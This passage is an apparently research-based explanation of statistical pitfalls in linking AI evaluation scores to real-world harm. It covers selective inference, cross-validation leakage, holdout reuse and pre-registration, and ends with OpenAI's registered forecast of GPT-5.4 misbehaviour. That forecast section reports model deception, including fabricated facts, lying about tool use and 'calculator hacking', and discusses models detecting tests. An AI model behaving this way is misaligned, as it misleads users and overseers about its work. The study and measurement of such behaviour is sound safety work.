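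For independent test statistics with known variance, the correction for the strongest predictor is a single division. Sood explains that if the winner is noise, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the runner-up's. The corrected p-value is therefore the winner's naive p-value divided by the runner-up's. The last column of this table gives the result of the Šidák correction, a slightly less strict relative of Bonferroni, for a search through 60 evaluations:

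| Winner's naive p-value | Runner-up's naive p-value | Conditional p-value | Šidák p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.058 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.83 | 0.030 |

The conditional test is better when one evaluation stands out, and much worse in the last row, where two evaluations both look strong. This is a problem for evaluations that measure nearly the same thing, although their correlation reduces it. If two evaluations have test statistics with a correlation of 0.75, Tibshirani and colleagues' formula turns p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 into a corrected p-value of about 0.09, instead of the 0.5 it would give if they were uncorrelated, because overlapping evaluations tend to have similar results anyway. Even a small corrected p-value shows only that the winner is related to harm, so a regulator can't conclude from it that the winner is a better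 choice than the runner-up.

Conditioning on more detail reduces a test's power. Tibshirani and colleagues simulated tables with 50 rows, 100 candidates and two real predictors. When forward selection selected a real predictor at the second step, their exact test detected it 35% of the time at the 10% level. An approximate version for a related procedure, which leaves out some of the inequalities, detected it about 82% of the time.

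Both papers assume normally distributed errors with a known variance. Lee and colleagues say researchers can estimate that variance from the full regression when there are more rows than predictors. With 20 models and 60 evaluations they can't, and may have to use a deliberate overestimate, which makes the test even more conservative.

### Intervals that hold for any selection rule

*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) gives confidence intervals that are valid however the analyst chose the equation. The intervals are wide enough to cover every coefficient in every equation the analyst could have chosen. With 20 evaluations, there are 20 × 2¹⁹ such coefficients, more than ten million. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus K standard errors. K is set so that, 95% of the time, the largest t-statistic among all those coefficients, measured from their true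 values, is below K.

The ordinary multiplier in a large sample is 1.96. With 20 uncorrelated evaluations and a known variance, K is about 3.0, so the intervals are about 1.5 times as wide. Correlation among the evaluations raises K, but never above 5.6 here. Berk and colleagues show that an analyst who searches all the equations for the single most significant coefficient needs the full K, so a smaller K would not guarantee coverage for every selection rule. The intervals are wider than necessary for an analyst who used a milder procedure.

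Lee and colleagues compared the methods on diabetes data, where the lasso had kept four predictors. Berk and colleagues' intervals were 1.36 times as wide as the naive ones, while the conditional intervals for strong effects were hardly wider. One of the four predictors was significant in the naive analysis but not with either correction.

Computing K exactly is practical only up to about 20 predictors, though upper bounds exist for more. If there are more evaluations than models, the researcher has to limit in advance how many evaluations each equation can include, and estimate the error variance from another source. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) notes that the method existed only for continuous outcomes, which rules out using it with a harm column that records only whether a serious incident occurred.

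### The lasso and stability selection

The lasso, a form of penalised regression, counteracts some of the exaggeration caused by searching through many evaluations, as model averaging does, but it doesn't test whether the evaluations it keeps are significant. Analysts usually set its penalty by cross-validation to improve forecasts, which doesn't fix the chance of keeping noise. If the evaluations are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso keeps exactly those whose correlation with harm exceeds a cut-off, as Freedman's screen does. Refitting an ordinary regression on the retained evaluations and reading its p-values brings the paradox back. Lee and colleagues add that the lasso tends to pick one predictor from a correlated group, so small changes in the data can change which one it keeps.

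In *Stability Selection* (2008), Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a way to make such lists more dependable. The analyst draws half the rows at random, runs the lasso on them, and notes which evaluations it keeps. After about 100 repetitions, the analyst lists only the evaluations that the lasso kept in a large share of the half-samples. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend a share between 60% and 90%.

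In return, the analyst gets a limit on the average number of noise evaluations on the final list:

average number of noise evaluations ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × k)

Here q is the average number of evaluations that the lasso keeps in each half-sample, π is the required share and k is the number of candidates. With 60 evaluations and π at 0.9, the lasso can keep almost seven per half-sample if the researcher accepts one noise evaluation on average. If the researcher wants that average to be 0.05, the lasso can keep only about 1.5. Each half-sample would contain just ten models, so the lasso would keep many real predictors too rarely to reach the required share. The formula assumes that the lasso does better than guessing and is equally likely to keep any noise evaluation.

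Evaluations that share a factor cause a different problem. Suppose five evaluations measure the same skill, the skill predicts harm, and the lasso picks one of the five at random from each half-sample. Each evaluation is then selected in about 20% of the half-samples, so none reaches even a 60% threshold. The final list could be empty even though the skill predicts harm.

### The width of the corrected intervals

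Critics object that corrected intervals are often too wide to be useful. They object mainly to conditional intervals, because the width of these depends on how narrowly a predictor passed selection. Suppose an evaluation passes a 5% screen with an estimate of 2.1 standard errors, just above the 1.96 cut-off. Its naive 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 4.1 standard errors. If the analyst conditions on both the selection and the sign of the estimate, as the simplest version of Lee and colleagues' method does, the interval runs from about −24 to 3.4. It is this wide because, when only estimates above the cut-off are considered, many different true effects, including large negative ones, could produce one just above it. *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (2018) proves that the average length of such intervals can be infinite, and finds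 in simulations that it usually is, except in somewhat extreme cases.

Part of that width comes from conditioning on the sign. If the analyst conditions only on the evaluation having passed, the interval shrinks to about −0.7 to 3.4. It still includes zero, as it should for an evaluation that barely passed. For an estimate of 4 standard errors, either method gives about 1.7 to 6.0, close to the naive interval of 2.0 to 6.0. Intervals can also be short in most samples even when their average length is infinite.

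Hybrid methods prevent the worst cases by combining conditional intervals with simultaneous ones. Sood shows that this always improves on splitting the 5% error allowance between the two methods and taking the better result, but suggests that the improvement can't be large. Another option is to add random noise to the scores before choosing a winner, which leaves more information for the test. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that this makes the choice of winner worse. A developer might accept that, but a regulator would find it hard to defend naming an evaluation that came first only after someone added noise.

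Neufeld and colleagues favour conditional guarantees but concede that requiring them can remove nearly all statistical power, in which case an average guarantee may be more realistic. For 20 models and 60 overlapping evaluations, the permutation test that treats whole families as blocks seems more practical, provided there are enough families.

Leeb and Pötscher identified a more basic problem with correcting an interval by estimating how the selected coefficient varies from sample to sample. *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* shows that this distribution depends in a complicated way on the unknown true coefficients, isn't normal and can even have two peaks. An estimate of the distribution can become accurate as rows accumulate, but the number of rows needed depends on those unknown coefficients, so no sample size guarantees that the estimate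 is close. The problem is worst for weak effects, where small changes in the data decide whether a predictor stays in the model. *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007) extends the result to selection by AIC. These results are a reason to distrust intervals made by simply rerunning the selection on resampled data.

Leeb and Pötscher's result doesn't rule out valid tests, and Lee and colleagues report that Leeb and Pötscher noted this themselves. Conditional methods avoid estimating the troublesome distribution by converting the estimate into a p-value whose distribution is known whatever the other coefficients are. Berk and colleagues don't need to estimate it either, because their multiplier covers the worst case.

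### Choices nobody wrote down

Few analysts follow a single procedure from start to finish. Berk and colleagues describe people who run several selection algorithms, look at plots of the errors, and then decide that only one of two similar variables belongs in the equation. Conditional tests can't cover such judgements, because nobody can write them as a set of inequalities. A permutation test can't cover them either, unless the analyst looks at thousands of shuffled tables and makes the same judgements for each one. Stability selection has the same limitation. If an analyst looks at the data and picks three favourites from a Benjamini–Hochberg list of 20, the share of noise among those three can be much larger than 5%.

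Bonferroni intervals for all 60 correlations remain valid when the analyst picks among them informally, because they hold for all 60 at once. Berk and colleagues' intervals remain valid when the analyst picks a whole equation that way. But both methods require the analyst to fix a complete list of candidates, including every pairing of prompt set and scorer, before looking at the outcomes. Neither covers switching from raw incident counts to incidents per user, or removing a model with an awkwardly high count, because those decisions change the harm column itself. A researcher who recorded every version could correct for these decisions too, for example by dividing the threshold by the number of harm measures tried, but without that record no one knows how large the correction should be.

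## Held-out validation and what happens when it is reused

A researcher who kept no record of the search can still get a valid test by holding some models out of the search. Suppose the researcher sets aside the harm figures for ten of the 20 models and searches the other ten however they like. They choose one evaluation and one way of counting harm, then compute a single correlation on the ten held-out models. If the chosen evaluation is noise and the two sets of models are independent, the correlation's p-value has a 5% chance of falling below 0.05 however long the search was, because the held-out figures were not used in the choice. In Freedman's example, refitting the 12 or 13 retained predictors on 100 fresh rows would lower the average F from about 4 to about 1.

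Splitting the models into two halves reduces statistical power. Across ten models, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.44 across all 20. Suppose one of 60 independent evaluations has a true correlation of 0.6 with harm and the other 59 are noise. In the first ten models, the strongest noise evaluation typically has a correlation of about 0.75, so the real predictor ranks first only a little over a quarter of the time. When it does, it passes the test on the other ten models about half the time. The split therefore finds the real predictor roughly one time in eight, while a Bonferroni correction on all 20 models finds it just under 30% of the time. An analyst who can list everything they tried is better off with the correction.

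### Selecting predictors before cross-validation

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. The analyst divides the rows into several parts, called folds, fits the equation on all but one of them and measures its error on the one left out. The analyst repeats this for each fold and averages the errors. The method fails if the analyst first selects the predictors using the whole table and then cross-validates only the final equation.

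Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman demonstrate the failure in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. The code listing *Example of a common cross-validation mistake* reproduces the passage. They simulate 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 pure-noise predictors, and keep the 100 predictors most correlated with the class. They then cross-validate a classifier that gives each sample the class of its nearest neighbour on those 100 predictors. The average cross-validated error over 50 simulations is 3%, although the true error of any classifier here is 50%.

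Leaving a sample out at that stage is too late, because it was already used to choose the predictors. Across all 50 samples, the two classes' means on the 100 retained predictors differ by about three quarters of a standard deviation on average. A held-out sample is therefore closer to its own class's mean than to the other's on about two thirds of these predictors.

The remedy is to repeat the selection for each fold, using only the rows outside that fold. The Stanford course page *K-fold cross-validation* does this for 200 simulated people and 1,000 noise genes, keeping 20 genes each time, and gets an error close to 50%.

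The mistake has also affected published work. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes gene studies with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of predictors. Their cross-validated error was close to zero, but the error on separate samples was 15 to 20% higher. In one case the cross-validated error was still zero after researchers scrambled the class labels.

Selecting predictors outside the folds also makes real predictors look stronger than they are. The lecture slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* revisit a 2002 study of 78 breast cancer patients. The researchers had chosen 70 of 4,918 genes by their correlation with the outcome and combined them into one predictor. In a regression with six clinical measures, the gene predictor had a coefficient of 4.10 and a z-score of 3.75, while the next highest z-score was 2.03. The slides then repeat the selection 13 times,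 each time leaving out six patients and predicting their outcomes from the other 72. The coefficient falls to 1.55 and the z-score to 2.30, about the same as that of one of the clinical measures. A composite of the best-looking AI evaluations would have the same unfair advantage over a simple predictor such as the number of users.

Everything the analyst learns from the data belongs inside the folds, including the choice of scorer and the size of a lasso penalty. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, test a nested procedure in which an inner round of cross-validation sets the tuning values and an outer round measures the error. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that rescaling or filtering the predictors on the whole table can bias the estimated error in either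 direction, even when these steps ignore the outcome. They found such steps in seven of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation. A researcher who computes a general-capability factor from all 20 models before splitting them does something similar.

Correct cross-validation measures the error of the procedure that produces a list of evaluations, not of any particular list. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* notes that once the analyst has used every sample to choose the final list of genes, no independent data remain to test it. Leaving out each of 20 models in turn can produce 20 different lists of evaluations. A low average error would reassure a developer who wants forecasts, but a regulator has to name particular evaluations, and the error doesn't show that those are the right ones.

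The estimate is also very noisy in small tables. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* describes an experiment with 295 breast cancer patients. Researchers drew 50 patients, built a classifier, estimated its error by leaving out one patient at a time, and compared the estimate with the error on the other 245. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimated and true errors had almost no relation. With ten samples per class, *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* (2020) found that the set of predictors with the lowest cross-validated error was not the best on new data. Repeating the random splits makes the average look steadier, but it adds no new data, as *Cross-validation* points out.

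### Which models to hold out

These methods assume that the held-out rows are independent of the rest, and for AI models that depends on how the researcher splits them.

| Models held out | What a good result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | Forecasts for other models from the same developers and period | Closely related models fall on both sides |
| All models from one family or developer | Forecasts for a developer that is not in the table | There are few developers to hold out |
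| The most recent models | Forecasts for the next releases | A shared trend over time can look like prediction |

A random split is the weakest test. In the earlier example of ten pairs of identical models, if the split happens to put one model from each pair in each half, the second half is an exact copy of the first. A noise evaluation with a correlation of 0.75 in the search then has the same correlation in the test. Real sister models are less alike, but Wang and colleagues' estimates of how much safety scores depend on the developer suggest the problem is serious.

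Holding out a whole family of models removes those copies. Schaeffer and colleagues left out one Llama 2 model at a time, but they could not hold out a family because all four models belonged to the same one. The same problem arises with satellite photographs. *generalization to new subsets* discusses a student with about 10,000 labelled pixels from only nine images, and recommends an experiment to measure how much the prediction error increases on new images. With five developers and four models each, the researcher can run five such tests, holding out one developer each time, but a correlation across four models has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, so it makes more sense to pool the forecast errors from all five tests.

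A split by release date comes closest to what a developer does with model 41. It also tests whether the relation between scores and harm stays the same as models change, which the other two splits mostly don't test. In Smith's simulation with drifting predictors, the error on fresh rows was about three times the error on the rows used for fitting. But a good result is easy to misread, because scores and incident counts have both been rising. A forecast based on any evaluation where newer models do better will then correctly predict more incidents for later models. The researcher should compare that forecast with one that uses only the release date.

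A regulator whose rule will apply to new companies most needs the split by developer, and a developer forecasting incidents from its next release most needs the split by date. None of the three splits can show that an evaluation only tracks a model's popularity.

### More conversations per model

Collecting more conversations from each model gives a more precise estimate of its misbehaviour rate. If the true rate is 1%, the standard error falls from 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 conversations to 0.01 with a million. Measurement error also shrinks a real correlation, and more data reduces that shrinkage. But more conversations per model don't make up for a shortage of models. Sheahan and Carroll had at least about 200,000 real conversations per model, but only five models in that comparison.

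The number of models limits how precisely a researcher can estimate the relation between scores and incident rates. If 20 models have perfectly measured scores and rates, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. Collecting more conversations would not narrow it.

Treating each conversation as a row makes the problem much worse. With 10,000 conversations for each of 20 models, the table has 200,000 rows, and a correlation of 0.0044 is significant. But all 10,000 rows for a model have the same evaluation score, so the analysis compares only 20 scores. If misbehaviour rates average 1% and vary between models with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, about 70% of noise evaluations will be significant. Splitting the conversations at random doesn't help, because every model then appears in both halves.

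### Using the held-out models again

Suppose the chosen evaluation fails on the ten held-out models, so the researcher switches to another scorer and tests again on the same ten models. If the attempts are independent and all the evaluations are noise, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Correcting for this is easy if the researcher wrote down all ten evaluations in advance, but harder if each result influenced the next choice, because the researcher's choices are then being fitted to the held-out models too.

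Machine learning competitions have the same problem on a larger scale. Teams submit a program, see its score on hidden data, adjust the program and submit again. Hardt describes how a team's position on the public leaderboard can keep improving while its program gets no better on new data, and warns that companies can make their internal benchmarks unreliable by reusing them in the same way.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, modelled an experiment on Freedman's to show how misleading a reused holdout set can be. They generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 holdout rows, each with 10,000 noise variables and a label decided by a coin flip. Their simulated analyst, who is fairly careful, keeps a variable only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero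 in each. She then takes the 500 variables with the strongest correlations and lets them vote on the label, each in the direction of its correlation. Over 100 repetitions, accuracy averaged more than 63% on both the training and holdout rows, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data.

Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figure. A noise variable has a 32% chance of passing in the training set and then a 16% chance of passing in the holdout set with the same sign, so about 500 of the 10,000 survive. Their correlations in the holdout set average only about 0.015, but their combined vote is correct there about 63% of the time. The analyst had already used the holdout set to check each variable, so she could no longer use it to test the classifier she built from the survivors.

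### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' answer is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can query the holdout set only through the algorithm. Each query concerns an average between 0 and 1, such as the accuracy of a classifier. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The analyst sets a tolerance T, a noise level and a budget B. The algorithm adds a random amount to T.
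2. For each query, the algorithm calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set, and draws another random amount to add to the tolerance.
3. If the gap between the two averages is within the noisy tolerance, the algorithm returns the training average.
4. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout average plus random noise, takes one off the budget and redraws the random amount from step 1.
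5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning answers.

(The introduction to the 2015 paper mentions a noisy training average for the case in step 4, but the printed algorithm returns the noisy holdout average.)

With T at 0.04, an analyst whose classifier has an accuracy of 0.52 on the training set and 0.50 on the holdout set will usually get back 0.52 and learn only that the two figures are close. If the training accuracy is 0.63 and the holdout accuracy is 0.50, the analyst gets a number near 0.50, and the drop from 0.63 is a sign of overfitting. The noise hides accidental details of the holdout set that the analyst might otherwise exploit in the next query.

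The proof relies on differential privacy, a concept from research on protecting personal data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing any one row changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. An analyst who sees the holdout set only through such an algorithm can't learn much about any single row, and therefore has trouble fitting its quirks. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, a shorter account of the same work, Dwork and colleagues give this limit for a query chosen this way, with n independent rows:

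P(holdout average misses the true average by more than ε) ≤ 6 × exp(−ε²n)

In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and estimated the accuracy to within the tolerance of 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 variables had a real but weak relation to the label, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues note that ordinary cross-validation would not have solved the problem. They used looser settings than the proof requires, so the evidence that the method worked here is partly empirical.

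The budget falls only when a query overfits, so careful analysts can run many queries. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than roughly the square of that size.

### Ten held-out models

These guarantees are of little use with ten models. For ε = 0.04 and n = 10, the formula gives an upper limit of 5.9 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. Reducing that limit to 5% would take about 3,000 independent models, and the full guarantee for Thresholdout requires far more. The theorem also assumes that every row is an independent draw from one unchanging population. New AI models descend from older ones and differ from them in ways that may change how scores relate to harm, and adding noise to the answers doesn't correct for that.

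Thresholdout is better suited to prompts. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score on one evaluation is reusing the prompts as a holdout set. An evaluator who can draw 10,000 prompts independently from the same source could keep them private and release scores only through Thresholdout. This would make the table's evaluation columns more trustworthy, but it wouldn't add any rows.

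For a handful of models, a simpler rule is more practical. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose that the analyst learn only whether each hypothesis passes or fails on the held-out data, not its p-value, and stop after one or a few successes. If the analyst stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so the analyst could in principle have written the whole sequence of hypotheses in advance by assuming each one would fail. An ordinary Bonferroni correction is therefore enough. With 20 attempts allowed on ten models, each evaluation needs an observed correlation of about 0.84 to pass. An evaluation with a true correlation of 0.6 would pass only about one time in ten.

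Someone also has to keep the held-out results secret. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that researchers could give a journal their held-out data without looking at it, then submit hypotheses for the journal to check. A company could do the same with private misbehaviour rates. But newspapers publish incident reports, so a researcher who already knows which chatbots caused scandals may unintentionally favour evaluations on which those chatbots scored badly, even if the harm column for those models stays hidden until the final test. Incident records are unseen only for models that the public has not yet used.

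## Pre-registration: the GPT-5.4 misbehaviour forecast

Predictions made before a model's release get a clean test, because nobody can fit a forecast to an incident record that doesn't exist yet. Pre-registration is one way to show readers that the predictions came first. The researcher posts the hypotheses, predictions and tests to a public archive that dates them, waits for the outcomes, and then runs the tests as written.

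### What a registration fixes

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for studies that use AI models as experimental subjects. The researcher specifies the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the rule for discarding unusable answers, the main outcome, and the statistical test with its threshold. If another model grades the answers, the researcher also specifies the grader's version and instructions. The researcher must also report what they tried beforehand, because a registered prompt may be the fifteenth version and the only one that gave the expected result.

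To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move towards a number one has just seen, varying the model, the wording, the treatment of outliers and other details. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check. Anyone who can choose among many prompt sets and scorers for an AI evaluation has the same freedom.

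Hardt objected in 2015 that registration works in some simple cases but is generally "too restrictive", because analysts now decide what to do next from what they have just found. He called attempts to limit them "ill-fated". The usual reply is that researchers may still explore freely, as long as they label the results as exploratory and test them again on new data. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* suggests that starting with exploration can be more efficient when there is no clear theory, which is the situation with AI incidents. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) adds that an analyst doesn't have to name the type of model in advance to get a valid estimate of its error on held-out data. A researcher could therefore search the records of 20 existing models in any way, then register the one forecast that results.

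*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* raises a different objection, that valid statistical inference doesn't require registration. The corrections described earlier support this, but they need a complete record of the search that readers believe. Registration helps make the record complete and credible.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI registered a forecast of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave after release. They used the same replay method as in the WildChat comparisons, but with recent ChatGPT conversations from the model's predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking again graded the new replies, and the share it flagged in each of 20 categories of misbehaviour became the forecast for that category. After the release, the team graded about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026, in the same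 way.

Eleven of the categories cover forbidden content, including harassment, extremism and unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine cover deception, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. One is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

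### The baselines and the hypotheses

A forecast is useful only if it beats a simpler prediction, so the team registered two baselines. One, the previous-rate baseline, assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2.

The Challenging Prompts baseline uses an existing OpenAI evaluation, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the forbidden-content categories. This comparison bears most directly on whether evaluation scores predict what happens after release. The score is a failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts, so the team had to convert it into a rate for ordinary use. For each category they fitted

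log(real rate) = α × log(evaluation failure rate) + β

to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. With two parameters and three models, each fit had one degree of freedom left, so the team had almost no way to tell whether the line described a real relation.

The forecasts from these lines could be far off. In non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts, while the three earlier models had failed on between 7.7% and 16.3% of them. The team therefore had to extend the line well beyond the data, and the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 11.4. In extremism, all three earlier models had scored zero failures. The team added half a failure to each count because zero has no logarithm, so any difference between the three adjusted scores came only from how many prompts each model had received.

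The team registered three hypotheses:

- **H1**, the primary one, was that the replay forecasts would be more accurate than the previous-rate baseline.
- **H2** was that they would be more accurate than the Challenging Prompts baseline.
- **H3** was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

For H1 and H2, the team scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a rate of p and the graders flag a share q of the real replies, the loss is

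loss = −[q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest when p equals q, and it gives far more weight to common misbehaviour than to rare misbehaviour. Forecasting half the true rate raises the loss about 70 times as much for fabricated facts, which appeared in 322 of every 100,000 replies, as for extremism, which appeared in 4.6. Williams and colleagues write that they care more about whether a forecast is wrong by a large factor than about its absolute error, but that errors measured as factors are poorly suited to statistical testing.

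The test compares the two methods' losses in each category and averages the differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The p-value is the share of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of plus and minus signs across the nine categories that would favour the replay forecasts at least as strongly as the real result. The test treats the categories as independent, which is doubtful if a single flaw in the replays affects several of them.

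### Three sets of results

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, leaving the hypotheses, categories and tests unchanged. Nobody on the team looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes until April 21. During the analysis they found two errors in the registered baseline figures and corrected them. Williams and colleagues report all three stages:

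| Stage | H1: categories won against previous rates | H1: p-value | H2: categories won against Challenging Prompts | H2: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The primary hypothesis failed at every stage. In the final version, the replay forecasts won in 11 categories but had a slightly larger average loss, because they did badly in two of the categories they lost. The forecast for fabricated facts was 127 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 322 and GPT-5.2's had been 268. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7, about a twentieth of the real 35.2. The forecast for lying about tools was 198, close to the real rate of 207 and far from the previous rate of 65. This large success nearly made up for the loss on fabricated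 facts alone.

Correcting a copying error raised H1's p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. Using the correct figure in the loss formula accounts for the whole change.

For H2, correcting the team's programming error in the Challenging Prompts estimates strengthened that baseline and raised the p-value from 3/512 to 24/512, or 0.047. Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat this result as confirmatory, even though it is below 0.05, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. It would also miss the 0.025 threshold under a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. The result also depends on non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism, where the Challenging Prompts estimates were furthest off. Leaving out any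 one of the three raises the p-value to 24/256, or 0.094.

The Challenging Prompts baseline was not hard to beat. Across the nine categories, using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have beaten it by about 95% of the margin that the replays achieved. Converting the evaluation scores this way therefore gave worse forecasts than ignoring them. The conversion was fitted to only three earlier models, so it may explain more of the error than the evaluation does.

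The audit for H3 found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The 0.003% threshold comes from assuming that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit catches any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour at the threshold would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The second assumption is the weak point. The evidence for it is that the same method, applied in retrospect, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

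### How blind the forecasts were

The April forecasts came more than three weeks after the measurement window closed, so the outcomes were already in OpenAI's logs. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* (Mertens and Krypotos, 2019) discusses this situation in psychology. A date stamp shows when the researchers wrote the plan, but not whether they had already seen the data. Mertens and Krypotos suggest that the people who hold the data record when they released it, or that an independent group run the analysis. Readers have only the OpenAI team's word that it had not seen the outcomes before forecasting, although the team is easier to trust because it published a failed primary hypothesis and two of its own errors.

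Even the March 6 registration may not have come before the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, is dated March 5. The measurement window was due to start seven days after deployment and opened on March 12, which also suggests a March 5 release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a gradual rollout, so the first forecasts may have preceded most of the model's use, and time zones could explain the rest of the gap. The forecasts still came well before the outcomes they were meant to predict.

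The system card also contains replay estimates for the 11 forbidden-content categories, so the estimates OpenAI published at release can be compared with the April forecasts. The April figures were closer to the real rate in eight of the 11. For sexual content, the estimate rose from 47 to 92 per 100,000, and the real rate was 110. For harassment, it fell from 47 to 37, further from the real rate of 63. Making the replays more realistic seems to have helped, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 had only the earlier estimates. OpenAI took them in the card as a further sign that "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely. By the later measurements, hateful content more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and calculator hacking and lying about tools both roughly tripled.

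Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the replay system and the live product. To check this, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, which removes any change in what users ask, and large errors remained. If the replays had matched the live system perfectly, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of the 21 for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. Another registered forecast could show whether the fix worked.

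### Twelve out of thirteen

The paper's most prominent result is how often the replays correctly predicted whether each kind of misbehaviour became more or less common from one model to the next. They were right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These are the cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, a cut-off that does not appear in any of the three registered hypotheses. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective.

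It is sensible to concentrate on large changes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that they matter most for risk, and the direction of a change from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 means little. But nobody knows before release which rates will change substantially. The restriction to large changes is also easily left out. The key points in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, for example, give the 92% figure without it.

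The paper lists all 27 cases, so it is possible to count them in other ways:

| Cases counted | Number | Replays correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| The same, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Real rate changed by less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All cases | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| All cases, without extremism | 24 | 17 | 16 |
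| GPT-5.4 only | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Extremism makes so much difference because of how the team scored ties. In the 13 cases with large changes, the two methods disagree on only five:

| Category | Models compared | Real rate per 100,000 | Replays | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 | up | tie |
| Extremism | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 2.0 to 0.8 | down | tie |
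| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 to 4.6 | up | tie |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 to 19.7 | down | up |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 24.9 to 15.9 | down | up |

Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted neither a rise nor a fall, and the team marked each tie as wrong. That is defensible, because an evaluation that every model passes can't predict a rise, and extremist content did become more common in GPT-5.4. But a tie is a different kind of failure from predicting the wrong direction, which happened in two of these five cases, both for violent wrongdoing. The extremism rates are also tiny. A rate of 0.8 per 100,000 in about 200,000 conversations is roughly two replies.

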